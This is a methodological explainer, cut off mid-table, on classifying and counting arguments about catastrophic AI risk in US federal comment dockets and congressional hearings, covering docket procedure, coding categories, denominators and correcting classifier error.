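# Public comments and congressional testimony as a record of arguments about AI risk

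## Comment dockets, hearings and the question put to them

Federal agencies in the United States gather outside opinion on artificial intelligence mainly by publishing notices and accepting written comments from anyone. Congressional committees do so mainly by inviting witnesses to hearings and questioning them. Since 2023, technology companies, trade associations, universities, advocacy groups and private citizens have provided thousands of comments and many hours of testimony about AI.

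Much of this material concerns whether government should regulate AI. One argument for regulation is that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or irreversible loss of human control, through misuse or by its own action. Opponents of AI rules can dispute that claim and say why, or they can pass over it and object that a rule would burden firms too heavily, that it would make the United States lose its lead over China, or that the wrong body is making it. The question is how often opponents did each. No published count appears to answer it directly. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, assembled comments from 40 federal AI proceedings, but they measured which sources commenters cited, and their data do not show which policies a comment favoured.

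### How a comment docket works

A docket is the public file an agency opens for one proceeding. It holds the agency's notice and the comments people send in reply. The agency publishes the notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with a docket number, a deadline and often a list of questions.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models, which are AI models whose learned numerical parameters anyone can download and run. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency inside that department, published its request for comment in the Federal Register as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA gave the public 30 days to respond and asked nine numbered questions, most of them with several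 parts. Some parts concerned which risks are the most severe, which are the most likely, and how they compare with the risks of closed models and of other software. Others concerned competition, licensing and the role of government. Commenters could skip any question and raise matters that NTIA had not asked about, so a company could write at length on competition and skip the questions about risk.

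The law sets no minimum period for comments on a proposed rule, but agencies typically allow at least 30 days, according to *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Anyone may comment, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, notes that the governing statute does not require commenters to identify themselves, although agencies may choose to collect identifying information. Most organisations sign their comments because they want the agency to know their position, but some individuals comment anonymously.

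The published comments omit some material. NTIA told commenters that it would generally post submissions without change and asked them to leave out anything confidential. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, lists business secrets, personal data and copyrighted works as material that may need protection. It reports that agencies often ask submitters to mark or black out business secrets before sending their comments.

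Some agencies remove more than that. In 2025 NITRD, the coordinating office for federal computing research, collected comments for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. On the page where it published them, NITRD says that it worked to take out proprietary, copyrighted and sensitive personal information and that it removed duplicate and non-responsive submissions. It gives no figure for what it removed. Form letters are one likely source of duplicates. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, treats three or more nearly identical letters sponsored by an organisation as a mass mailing, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

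These editing choices affect any percentage later calculated from the comments. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments, including 146 that they could get only through a freedom-of-information request. They set aside 10,452 as too short to hold much substance, about four-fifths of which came from individuals. After further exclusions, 2,664 comments remained, with businesses as the largest group at 709. A percentage of all comments in these dockets therefore mostly reflects short comments from private citizens, while a percentage of the longer ones gives organisations far more weight. Neither is wrong, but each is hard to interpret unless its author says which comments it covers.

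### Requests for information and proposed rules

A request for information (RFI), which some agencies call a request for comment, asks the public questions without proposing anything binding. A proposed rule is a draft regulation. The two have very different legal consequences, though they can look much alike to a commenter because the agency opens a docket and takes written comments for both.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, requires the notice of a proposed rule to cite the agency's legal authority and to give either the rule's substance or the subjects and issues involved. Once comments close, the agency must consider the relevant material and publish a short statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, it must respond only to what courts have called "significant" comments. This duty comes from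 judges. Nothing in the Act exactly says agencies must respond to comments, according to a post on *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, but lower courts have long enforced the obligation.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows what an unanswered comment can do. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a single ozone plan for 23 states. It chose the pollution controls by estimating the point at which more spending across all those states would do little more to improve air quality. Commenters warned that this point might move if some states dropped out. In the final rule, EPA said the plan would continue for whichever states remained, but it did not explain why the same controls would still make sense. Court orders eventually removed 12 of the states, which together accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions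 the plan was meant to address.

The justices voted five to four to put the rule on hold for the states and companies that had asked for relief. The majority thought these challengers would probably win because EPA had given no reasoned response to the concern. It also held that a challenger need not have made the identical argument in the comment period, as long as the agency had notice of the objection. This was an interim order in a Clean Air Act case, not a final ruling on how every agency must respond to comments. Still, after this order, a lawyer advising an opponent of an AI rule would put every serious objection in the docket.

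Suppose an agency justified a duty on AI developers by citing the danger of mass-casualty misuse. A comment giving reasons to doubt that danger would challenge the basis for the rule, and if the agency ignored it, the commenter could raise that in court. A comment that only called the danger hypothetical would support a much weaker challenge. Rulemaking therefore gives commenters an incentive to explain why they doubt a danger, which an RFI does not. It also gives them an incentive to document objections about cost and legal authority, which may be easier to support with evidence.

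An agency's answer to a comment also doesn't prove that the comment changed anything. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

An agency that issues an RFI has no draft to defend and no duty to reply, and commenters have no final rule to challenge. The Department of Health and Human Services says in its guide for commenters that such requests "sometimes lead to formal rulemaking" and encourages people to answer them for that reason. Often the result is a report or a plan. NTIA used its 2024 request to prepare a report to the president.

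The wording of a request matters more when the agency does not have to reply, because commenters then mainly aim to be useful or persuasive on the agency's own terms. NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) sought input on a plan with the stated aims of sustaining and enhancing "America's AI dominance" and keeping unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. A company that wrote about burdensome requirements and China was answering the question asked, so its omission of extinction is weaker evidence of evasion than the same omission would be in the open-weight docket, where NTIA had asked directly about severe risks.

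### How a hearing differs

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), witnesses need a committee's invitation to testify, and staff identify and often interview candidates before invitations go out. Committees generally try to include a range of views, but they may invite only people who hold particular views.

In both chambers, a majority of the minority-party members on a committee can demand a day of hearings with witnesses of their own choosing, though the Senate exempts its Appropriations Committee. They seldom invoke this right formally because the parties usually negotiate the witness list. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) notes that when House members do invoke it, the majority party still controls the schedule and logistics.

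Witnesses before most Senate committees must file a written statement at least a day ahead, then give a short oral version, often under a time limit. According to a companion Congressional Research Service report, also titled *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committee staff have often drafted the questions senators then ask, and several committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness in the first round. Senators may send further questions to be answered in writing. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation. The printed record can include the written statements, the later answers and letters from people who never appeared, so a single hearing may yield several documents from one witness, some much more carefully prepared than others.

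The committee picks the witnesses, so the share who doubt catastrophic risk at a given hearing reflects the invitation list more than opinion among opponents of regulation. Hearings do have one advantage over dockets, because senators can press witnesses on a subject that a commenter could leave out. For example, a senator may directly ask a witness who would rather talk about China whether AI could kill people on a large scale, and the witness has to respond.

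### The catastrophic-risk argument in five premises

People state the argument for catastrophic risk in many ways, and few set it out step by step. To tell what an opponent is denying, it helps to split the argument into premises that a person could accept or reject separately:

1. **Capability.** Developers will build AI systems able to cause mass harm, or to help people cause it, soon enough to matter for decisions that lawmakers face now.
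2. **Added danger.** These systems will make such harm materially easier or more likely than existing tools and information already do.
3. **Route to harm.** Some people will try to use the systems for mass harm, or some systems will pursue aims that their developers did not intend and will resist correction.
4. **Weak safeguards.** Developers' own precautions, existing law and ordinary defences such as public health and computer security will not reliably stop this.
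5. **Severity.** A failure could kill a very large number of people or end human control for good, so society could not count on learning from the first disaster.

The conclusion is that AI could cause a catastrophe of the kind defined above. For the argument to work, the premises only have to be jointly probable enough that a reasonable government would take notice, so an opponent can challenge it by arguing that one of them is very unlikely.

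Someone who expects AI progress to stall well short of dangerous abilities rejects premise 1. Someone who claims that a model gives a would-be poisoner no information that a library doesn't disputes premise 2. This objection works mainly against the misuse version of the argument, since a library does not act on its own. The objection that software has no aims of its own applies to premise 3, and confidence in company testing or criminal law is a reason to reject premise 4. A person might also accept the first four premises and hold that the damage would be serious but recoverable.

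The conclusion does not say what government should do. Getting from "AI could cause a catastrophe" to "Congress should license AI developers" requires further claims: that the licence would reduce the danger, that the benefit would exceed the cost, that foreign rivals would not gain too much from it, and that Congress is the right body to act. Objections about cost, competition and jurisdiction usually dispute these further claims, and a person can raise all of them while accepting all five premises or none. Some objections are harder to classify. An opponent who says existing law is enough may be denying premise 4, or may only be saying that no new regulator should have power, and readers need the whole passage to tell which.

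### Why the record is worth reading

Before 2023 an American company had little practical reason to answer an argument about human extinction in a government filing. That changed as the argument began to influence policy. The executive order of October 2023 defined a class of powerful models partly by the serious risks they might pose to security and public health. It also used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and NTIA then asked commenters to assess how well that threshold measured risk. Companies that disliked this approach now had a concrete reason to say the danger was overstated, if they thought so.

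Many could also pay for the work. Tran and colleagues say the AI industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in influencing policy through the media, lobbying and congressional testimony. They value comments as a record of what firms "are willing to put down on paper". The documents are dated, most of those from organisations are named, and all are addressed to officials with a decision to make. They are therefore better evidence of a public position than a remark in an interview. An opponent with a strong rebuttal also had repeated chances to file it.

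Comments are weaker evidence of belief because they are advocacy, and a lawyer may choose the argument most likely to work over the one the client finds most convincing. Money doesn't guarantee a well-supported filing either. The same researchers found that comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments of equal length from businesses.

### The proceedings

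The evidence comes from the proceedings below. Only the 2024 reporting proposal was a proposed rule, which meant the agency had to answer significant comments before issuing a final rule.

- **April to June 2023:** NTIA (2023) requests comment on AI accountability (docket NTIA-2023-0005).
- **May 2023 to September 2024:** a Senate Judiciary subcommittee holds its Oversight of AI hearings.
- **December 2023:** senators host an invitation-only forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios".
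- **February to March 2024:** NTIA requests comment on open-weight models (docket NTIA-2023-0009).
- **September to October 2024:** the Commerce Department takes comments on a proposed rule requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to it.
- **February to March 2025:** NITRD collects responses for the AI Action Plan.
- **September to October 2025:** the White House science office asks which federal regulations hinder AI.
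- **2025 and 2026:** committees of both chambers hold further hearings on AI.

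## How the arguments can be classified and counted

Anyone counting the arguments in these proceedings must first decide what qualifies as each kind of argument and which comments to include. Either decision can make the total several times larger or smaller.

### Nine categories

Each of the categories below has a one-sentence test.

| Category | Test |
|---|---|
| Direct dispute | The writer denies a premise or the conclusion of the catastrophic-risk argument and gives a reason. |
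| Bare dismissal | The writer calls the catastrophic risk speculative, hypothetical or exaggerated and gives no reason. |
| Marginal-risk argument | The writer wants officials to judge a model by the danger it adds to what existing tools and information already allow. |
| Cost argument | The writer objects that a measure would burden firms, researchers or users too much, whatever the risk. |
| Competitiveness argument | The writer objects that a measure would cost the United States its lead over rivals, chiefly China. |
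| Jurisdiction argument | The writer objects to who would regulate: federal or state government, this agency or another, or anyone beyond existing law. |
| Other-harms argument | The writer holds that present harms, such as discrimination or job loss, deserve the attention instead. |
| Affirmation | The writer states that the catastrophic risk is real and calls for action. |
| Silence | The writer makes no statement about catastrophic risk anywhere in the submission. |

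One submission may receive several codes. For example, a company can complain about cost, warn about China and deny that AI could help anyone build a weapon. A submission coded as silence cannot also be coded as a direct dispute, a bare dismissal or an affirmation, but it often has a code for cost or jurisdiction.

Every code except silence applies to a passage, and a paragraph is usually the right length. In *Stakeholder Suite*, Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues (2025) chose paragraphs for their software, which maps public debates, because single sentences are often too short to convey their full meaning. A coder can record silence only after reading the whole submission.

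### Borderline cases

A writer's choice of words is a poor guide to what the writer fears. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" loosely, often as synonyms. A coder therefore has to look at the outcome the writer describes. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, quote a filing in which a Harvard research network warned of an "existential challenge to free societies". The network meant AI that manipulates voters, which is neither mass death nor loss of human control, so the passage does not count as an affirmation. It counts as an other-harms argument only if the network also said that elections deserve attention instead of catastrophe.

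A bare dismissal and a direct dispute can appear in neighbouring sentences. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told a newspaper in 2024 that the claim of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". On its own, that sentence is a bare dismissal. She then said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Here she gives a reason and denies that AI would pursue harmful aims of its own, so the passage counts as a direct dispute. She added that the focus on existential threats draws attention away from more important present matters, so the passage also gets the other-harms code.

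An argument can count as a direct dispute even if its reasoning is weak. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it can do the most harm, and they cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a hypothetical doomsday computer: "don't build one." They think most versions of this argument underestimate what a superintelligent system could do. The argument is still a direct dispute because it denies that safeguards would fail. By contrast, their reconstruction of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms contains no premise about whether extinction is likely, so a person who makes only that claim has made an other-harms argument.

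The marginal-risk argument is easy to confuse with a denial of danger. A commenter who asks officials to compare an open-weight model with a search engine is proposing a way to measure the model's risk, and the comparison could show that the model adds danger. If the commenter also claims that the model offers nothing new and gives a reason, the passage is a direct dispute as well.

Objections to particular measures overlap too. Carvão and colleagues quote several from filings on the 2025 AI Action Plan:

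- True Ventures, a venture capital firm, called mandatory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". This is a cost argument. Harm to small American firms in competition with large American firms does not make it a competitiveness argument.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that "excessively burdensome requirements" in export controls could put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. It gets both codes, since the burden is the complaint and lost ground to foreign rivals is the consequence.
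- OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wanted federal law to displace state law and so avoid a "patchwork of regulations that risks bogging down innovation". This is a jurisdiction argument with a cost argument inside it.
- Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, objected to "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". "Onerous" makes it a cost argument. Whether it is also a bare dismissal depends on which fear the firm meant, and those words don't settle that.

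The competitiveness code applies only when the writer objects to a measure, so a mention of China isn't enough. *Developing an AI Action Plan*, a submission from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, names competition with China as one of three considerations behind its recommendations. Another is that highly capable AI presents "sui generis risks to public safety and national security". That comes close to an affirmation, but the passage doesn't specify mass death or loss of control, and it notes that experts disagree widely about how severe the risks are.

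Conditional statements fit none of the risk categories. According to Carvão and colleagues, the AI developer Anthropic wrote that companies should have to test their systems "if there is evidence" of critical national security risks. A writer could say this whether they believed the evidence was overwhelming or absent. If the rest of the submission doesn't make the writer's view clear, it should be recorded as raising the subject without taking a position.

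Silence can also be hard to classify, as when a company promises to manage "risk" throughout a filing but never says what could go wrong. If no passage describes a catastrophe, the company counts as silent about it, but this does not show what its executives believe. Imbue's *The need for trust*, an AI company's analysis of comments that individuals sent to NTIA in 2023, similarly cautions that people who raise an issue less often may still care about it.

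### Zack Davis's comment

In 2025 Zack M. Davis, a computer programmer writing as a private citizen, sent the government a one-page comment on the AI Action Plan. He describes today's AI as a useful tool, much like any other computer program, and calls "far too many concerns" about misinformation or misuse of existing systems "overblown". But he writes that with machines that could do everything humans can do and more, "there's a serious risk of humans losing control ...".

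Davis cites in support a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of experts signed it, including the heads of three leading AI companies. Davis admits that he finds it hard to judge when the threat will emerge or which policy would be best, but he asks the government to fund the U.S. AI Safety Institute well and to make developers report their most advanced training runs. He thinks reporting would give officials visibility "without unduly burdening innovation".

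Someone searching the docket for "overblown" would classify Davis as dismissing AI risk. A search for "burdening innovation" would make his comment look like a cost argument, although he uses the phrase to defend a reporting rule. A search for "extinction" would lead to the right code, but only by luck. The word appears only in the statement he quotes, and another commenter could quote the same statement to attack it.

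Under the tests above, the comment is an affirmation. The "overblown" sentence gets no code, because a person can think today's systems are harmless and still accept every premise of an argument about future systems. Another careful coder might read "misuse" as including weapons and record a direct dispute limited to existing systems. Either reading is better than a single label such as "sceptical" or "worried", which would discard half of what Davis wrote. It is safest to print the code beside the words it is based on.

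### The choice of denominator

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agency publishes 326 comments on AI, 85 of them from organisations and the rest from individuals. Forty of the 326 mention catastrophe. Ten contain a direct dispute, and all ten come from organisations.

| Comments in the denominator (invented) | Share containing a direct dispute |
|---|---|
| All 326 | 3.1% |
| The 85 not written by individuals | 11.8% |
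| The 40 that mention catastrophe | 25% |

Disputing the risk looks very rare from the first figure alone and common from the last alone, though both describe the same ten comments. The 25 percent figure also leaves out everyone who didn't address the subject, so it cannot show how often people talked about something else instead.

None of the three denominators can be used to calculate a share of opponents of AI rules, because all three also include supporters and people with no view on regulation. If 50 of the invented comments opposed rules, and the ten disputes were among them, that share would be 20 percent. Calculating it would require coding every comment for its position on regulation as well as its arguments.

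Direct disputes, measured as a percentage of codes, can also become a smaller share without becoming fewer. If the 326 comments carried 900 codes in total, direct disputes would be 1.1 percent of the codes. That percentage would fall if companies added more complaints about cost to their filings.

Researchers also change the denominator when they remove weak comments. Carvão and colleagues had a language model discard submissions that were unserious, off-topic or vague, and one of their examples is a comment calling AI a "huckster scam". This filter is reasonable in a study of policy proposals, but in a count of bare dismissals it could remove some of the statements the researcher wants to count.

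### Duplicates, form letters and attachments

If 100 of the 326 invented comments were copies of one form letter, the docket would hold 227 distinct texts, and the ten disputes would be 4.4 percent of them. A report should say whether it counts texts, which measures the variety of arguments, or senders, which measures how many people put their names to them.

Copied comments can differ slightly. Tran and colleagues show two comments that match almost word for word, except that one sender is a skilled artist in the animation industry and the other owns a small animation studio. They compared the text of every pair of comments within a docket and flagged pairs more than 90 percent similar. They checked all 47 near-duplicate pairs by hand and found only trivial differences, though a search for exact copies would have missed these pairs.

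It is important to collect attachments because companies tend to put their arguments in PDF files. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, found that the Regulations.gov service for downloading comments in bulk did not supply links to the attached files, so they had to work out the addresses themselves. A researcher who collected only the text typed into the web form would record no arguments from a company that made its whole case in an attachment.

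Studies treat attachments differently. Tran and colleagues kept only the first file in each submission, after checking 165 submissions with several files and finding that the extra files were mostly copies or supporting material such as news articles. According to Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA's AI RFC*, staff instead added the text of each attachment to the comment. A count of arguments should include a commenter's own letter wherever it appears, but not an attached research paper by someone else unless the commenter adopts its claims.

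### Counting a rare argument by machine

Dockets with thousands of comments take a long time to read, so researchers increasingly use language models to sort them. This works much less well for rare arguments than for common ones.

A classifier's sensitivity for a category is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose direct disputes make up 3 percent of a docket of 2,000 comments, and a classifier detects them with a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. These figures are also invented.

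The docket contains 60 direct disputes, of which the classifier flags 51 and misses 9. It also wrongly flags 97 of the other 1,940 comments, or 5 percent. In total it flags 148 comments, or 7.4 percent of the docket, which is more than double the true share of 3 percent. About two thirds of the flags are wrong, despite the small error rate, because comments without a dispute far outnumber those with one.

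If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct the total. The flagged share is the sum of the true cases caught and the other comments wrongly caught:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

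true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.074 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.024 ÷ 0.80, which recovers the 3 percent. The formula corrects only the total and does not identify the 97 comments the classifier flagged by mistake, so anyone quoting a flagged comment as a dispute would have to read it first.

Corrections on real data can be just as large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model searched 2,977 British police logs for several kinds of vulnerability and found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8 percent of them. After people reviewed some of the results, the corrected estimate was 5.0 percent.

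The formula's result depends heavily on the classifier's specificity, which researchers have to estimate. With the same 7.4 percent of comments flagged, the corrected share would be 5.4 percent if the true specificity were 97 percent, and 0.5 percent if it were 93 percent. If a team hand-codes 100 comments that contain no dispute and finds that the classifier wrongly flagged five, the real rate of false flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. At 2 percent, the corrected share is about 6.5 percent, and at 11 percent it falls below zero, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used this correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, set such results to zero.

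They also assumed that the error rates stayed the same across all 65,704 pairs of items they compared. That would be risky in a docket, since a model tested on short letters from artists may make different mistakes on a forty-page corporate filing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends drawing the items to check from the same random sample as the main estimate, so that hard material appears in both.

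Narrowing the search first helps more than any formula. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) concerns police crash reports that mention pregnancy, about one in a thousand. At that rate, almost any error in specificity would produce more false cases than true ones, so the paper applies its correction only within a smaller group of reports picked out by a first search. In the invented docket of 326 comments, the equivalent group is the 40 that mention catastrophe. Ten of those directly dispute the danger, and the same classifier would be wrong in about 15 percent of its flags, compared with two thirds across the whole docket. Forty comments are also few enough to read. The first search would miss anyone who disputed the danger in unexpected words, so someone would still need to read a random sample of the other 286.

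### Agreement between people and between models

Percentages of agreement are misleading for rare categories. Two coders who each marked 3 percent of comments at random, without reading them, would agree about 94 percent of the time, almost always because both had marked nothing. Researchers therefore often use kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When four members of Tran's team marked citations in six comments, they reached a kappa of 0.71 for the location of citations and 1.00 for their type. Coders may agree less on denials of AI risk, which usually lack visible markers such as the footnote numbers that identify citations.

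The study by Najera and colleagues is closer to the task here. They gave four language models 1,260 comments on a federal rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. The models matched human labels 91 to 96 percent of the time when identifying whether a commenter supported or opposed the rule, but only 41 to 70 percent of the time when identifying the main argument. For the main argument, the models used 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed for the same docket, and all four chose the same category for only 29.9 percent of comments. When the models could create their own labels, all four agreed on 1.4 percent.

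These figures may exaggerate the problem for AI dockets, because each model had to pick one main argument per comment and many comments contained several. The nine categories above avoid this problem by allowing more than one code. Still, high reported accuracy in identifying who supports regulation does not show that a study can identify their reasons.

Yes-or-no questions are easier, and Imbue used them for the 2023 comments. It asked GPT-4 and paid volunteers 15 questions about each comment, then compared their answers with those of its staff for 18 comments. GPT-4 did slightly better than the volunteers. Both were more likely to report a concern that was absent than to miss one that was present. The volunteers agreed least on whether a commenter feared AI that lacked human values or behaved out of control, the questions closest to catastrophic risk. Imbue had also rewritten or dropped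 questions on which people failed to agree, so its results reflect the easier part of the subject.

Human labels can be wrong or unstable too. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 apparent mistakes by two models and found that a significant portion were the human annotators' mistakes, although most were the models'. Totals can also depend on whose labels are used as the standard. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the corrected share of educational posts was 12.7 percent with one annotator's labels and 24.0 percent with another's. Najera's annotator changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing the models' answers, although the sample deliberately included difficult comments.

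Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people working separately. Carvão and colleagues checked their method partly by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed on about 99 percent of institution types and 85 percent of worldviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer, so some of the agreement on worldviews may be shared error. People who train together can also share errors, but they can explain their choices to each other and revise a test that both have misread.

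### The case tables

A credible count of direct disputes would need a stated denominator, a random sample, and two people coding it separately, with their kappa reported for each category. The simpler case tables in the following sections list only the submissions or statements read for each proceeding, coded with the nine categories. These entries were not randomly sampled; they were usually chosen because the organisation is prominent or the passage bears directly on catastrophic risk.

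These tables cannot be used to estimate percentages. If four of six companies in a table never mention catastrophe, the share across the docket could still be far higher or lower. A table can establish that a named person or organisation made a particular argument to the government, and in what words. An entry counts as silence only when the complete submission or statement contains nothing on the subject, and a note identifies any witness whom no senator asked about catastrophe.

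## The 2023 inquiry into AI accountability

NTIA opened the first large federal docket on AI after the release of ChatGPT. It published its request for comment on 13 April 2023 and accepted responses until 12 June. The agency wanted to know how companies could show outsiders that an AI system is "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy", and it planned to write a report from the answers. Its questions covered cost, competition and the role of government, so a company that disliked the prospect of new rules could discuss those subjects by answering them, but it would mostly have had to bring up catastrophe on its own.

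### What NTIA asked

NTIA asked 34 questions, most of them about how to check AI systems. It explained that an "assessment" often means a company's internal review of its own system, while an "audit" often means an outside review against accepted benchmarks. It asked what these reviews should cover, when they should happen, what records developers should keep and what government should require. It listed bias, effectiveness, privacy and transparency as common subjects of audits, and added misinformation and deepfakes for chatbots and social media.

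NTIA did not mention extinction, mass death or loss of human control in any question. It came closest in question 4, on whether accountability mechanisms can deal with "systemic and/or collective risks of harm". Its examples included workplace safety, the democratic process, human autonomy and "emergent risks". In question 17, it asked how to calculate a technology's risk and who should do it. A sceptic could have used either question to argue that catastrophe was too unlikely to justify audits, but NTIA had not claimed otherwise.

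It asked for the other arguments much more directly:

- **Competitiveness:** whether any mechanisms "unduly impact AI innovation and the competitiveness of U.S. developers" (question 7).
- **Cost:** what audits cost, who should pay, and what might follow from requirements that impose significant costs (question 28).
- **Jurisdiction:** whether the lack of a federal AI law is a barrier to accountability (question 26), what role government should have, "if any" (question 30), and whether requirements should be uniform across the country (question 34).

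NTIA invited input on relevant questions it had not asked, but on its website, in *Request for Comments* (2023), it said that comments "should respond to questions posed in the RFC". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which filed its own comments, gave similar advice in *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), urging others to understand what type of information NTIA was seeking.

NTIA wrote its questions before AI executives and researchers published their one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023. The press covered that warning extensively, according to Tech Policy Press' *NTIA's balanced approach supporting open foundation models while tackling AI misuse*, and the docket was still open. A company could have rebutted the warning in its filing, but no official had asked it to. A filing that discussed only audit costs is therefore weak evidence of what the company thought about extinction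 risk.

### Who replied

A few days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 comments. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, NTIA's final report on the inquiry, gives approximate shares for each type of commenter. Imbue, an AI company that filed a comment of its own, made a separate count in Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?*

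| Type of commenter | Goodman | Imbue |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | about 1,250 | 1,262 |
| Organisations | about 175 | 186 |
| Companies and industry groups | about 48% of organisations, or 84 | 83 |
| Nonprofits | about 37% of organisations, or 65 | 76 |
| Academic and research groups | about 15% of organisations, or 26 | 27 |

The two counts agree closely on industry and differ mainly on nonprofits. Imbue tried to find and reclassify some organisations' comments that had been submitted under an individual employee's name, which may explain part of the difference. In both counts, individuals wrote nearly nine in ten comments, so readers can learn very little about companies from a percentage of the whole docket.

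### What individuals wrote

For its second analysis, Imbue had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about the roughly 1,200 comments from individuals. Its staff chose this format because it was more reliable than asking the model to describe each comment's concerns. The answers also improved when staff asked about loss of privacy alone, instead of grouping it with misuse of data as they had at first. The model had trouble with comments that used graphics or were in a language other than English.

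Most individual commenters were pessimistic about AI. Worries about job loss and copyright came up much more often than worries about discrimination or uncontrollable systems. Only 9 percent of comments described a personal harm, while two thirds described harm to a group. Imbue takes this to mean that people were writing more from fear than from experience.

The commenters were unrepresentative of Americans. Artists make up 1.6 percent of the U.S. workforce, according to the government figure Imbue cites, but 21 percent of commenters described themselves as artists. Imbue also notes that the request came from the Commerce Department, which would seem a natural place to send complaints about income and intellectual property.

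NTIA reached a similar result without a language model. An employee read every comment, and Goodman reports that about 47 percent of individuals were alarmed that developers were training AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. She describes a second significant concern, that malicious people would use AI for destructive purposes, but gives no percentage. Her summary also doesn't separate commenters who may have had mass killing in mind from those who may have meant fraud. Neither analysis shows how many individuals affirmed the catastrophic risk.

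Both are even less informative about opponents of regulation, because so few individuals opposed it. According to Imbue, three quarters called for AI regulation. The remaining quarter was only about 300 people, and many of them may have taken no position. Imbue cites a few commenters who complained that regulation hampers progress, but it doesn't say whether they thought AI was safe.

### What organisations wrote

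Imbue found that companies and industry groups generally wanted to regulate themselves, while nonprofits and academics pushed harder for enforceable law. Companies that accepted government regulation typically wanted it to be narrow. The main exceptions among nonprofits and research groups were those whose mission is to limit government.

Imbue supports this division with quotations. It counts how many organisations used certain terms, but not how many held each position, and it describes no procedure for coding their comments. Of the 52 corporations, 20 used the exact phrase "risk-based" to describe the regulation they had in mind, and 27 mentioned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Everyone who mentioned NIST's guide or a similar standard did so favourably.

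Imbue was the only one of those 20 corporations to oppose risk-based regulation, which it thinks favours companies by replacing legal liability with internal paperwork. It would rather make companies responsible for the consequences of what they build. This position may have influenced its description of a near consensus among corporations, although the quotations it prints do show companies asking for self-regulation.

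The division is less clear in Goodman's footnotes. She cites Anthropic and the accounting firm PwC alongside the labour federation AFL-CIO as supporters of mandatory measures. She also cites Microsoft for proposing licences for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. She lists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable, the think tank R Street and OpenAI on the voluntary side. But elsewhere she cites OpenAI for considering a requirement that developers assess risks before release, so classifying it simply as an opponent of rules would leave out part of its comment.

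Imbue found that many companies recommended a practice without identifying the specific harm it was supposed to prevent. If a company names no harm at all, its failure to mention extinction can't be read as a judgment about extinction in particular.

### Seven organisations' arguments

The table below applies the nine categories to passages that Goodman or Imbue quoted or summarised. Each passage comes from a longer filing, so an organisation may have made arguments that the table doesn't show. The first three organisations work on catastrophic risk. ADP and Johnson & Johnson preferred self-regulation to new rules.

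| Organisation | Argument or proposal | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | Certify the most advanced models before release, checking information security, safety culture and technical safety | None |
| Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | Test models for dangerous capabilities beyond their intended use, letting testers fine-tune them (train them further) and use other widely available specialised tools | None |
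| SaferAI, a nonprofit | Test for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside auditors and restrict how people can use the models | None |
| Anthropic, an AI developer | Require adversarial testing before release and tell regulators confidentially about large training runs | None |
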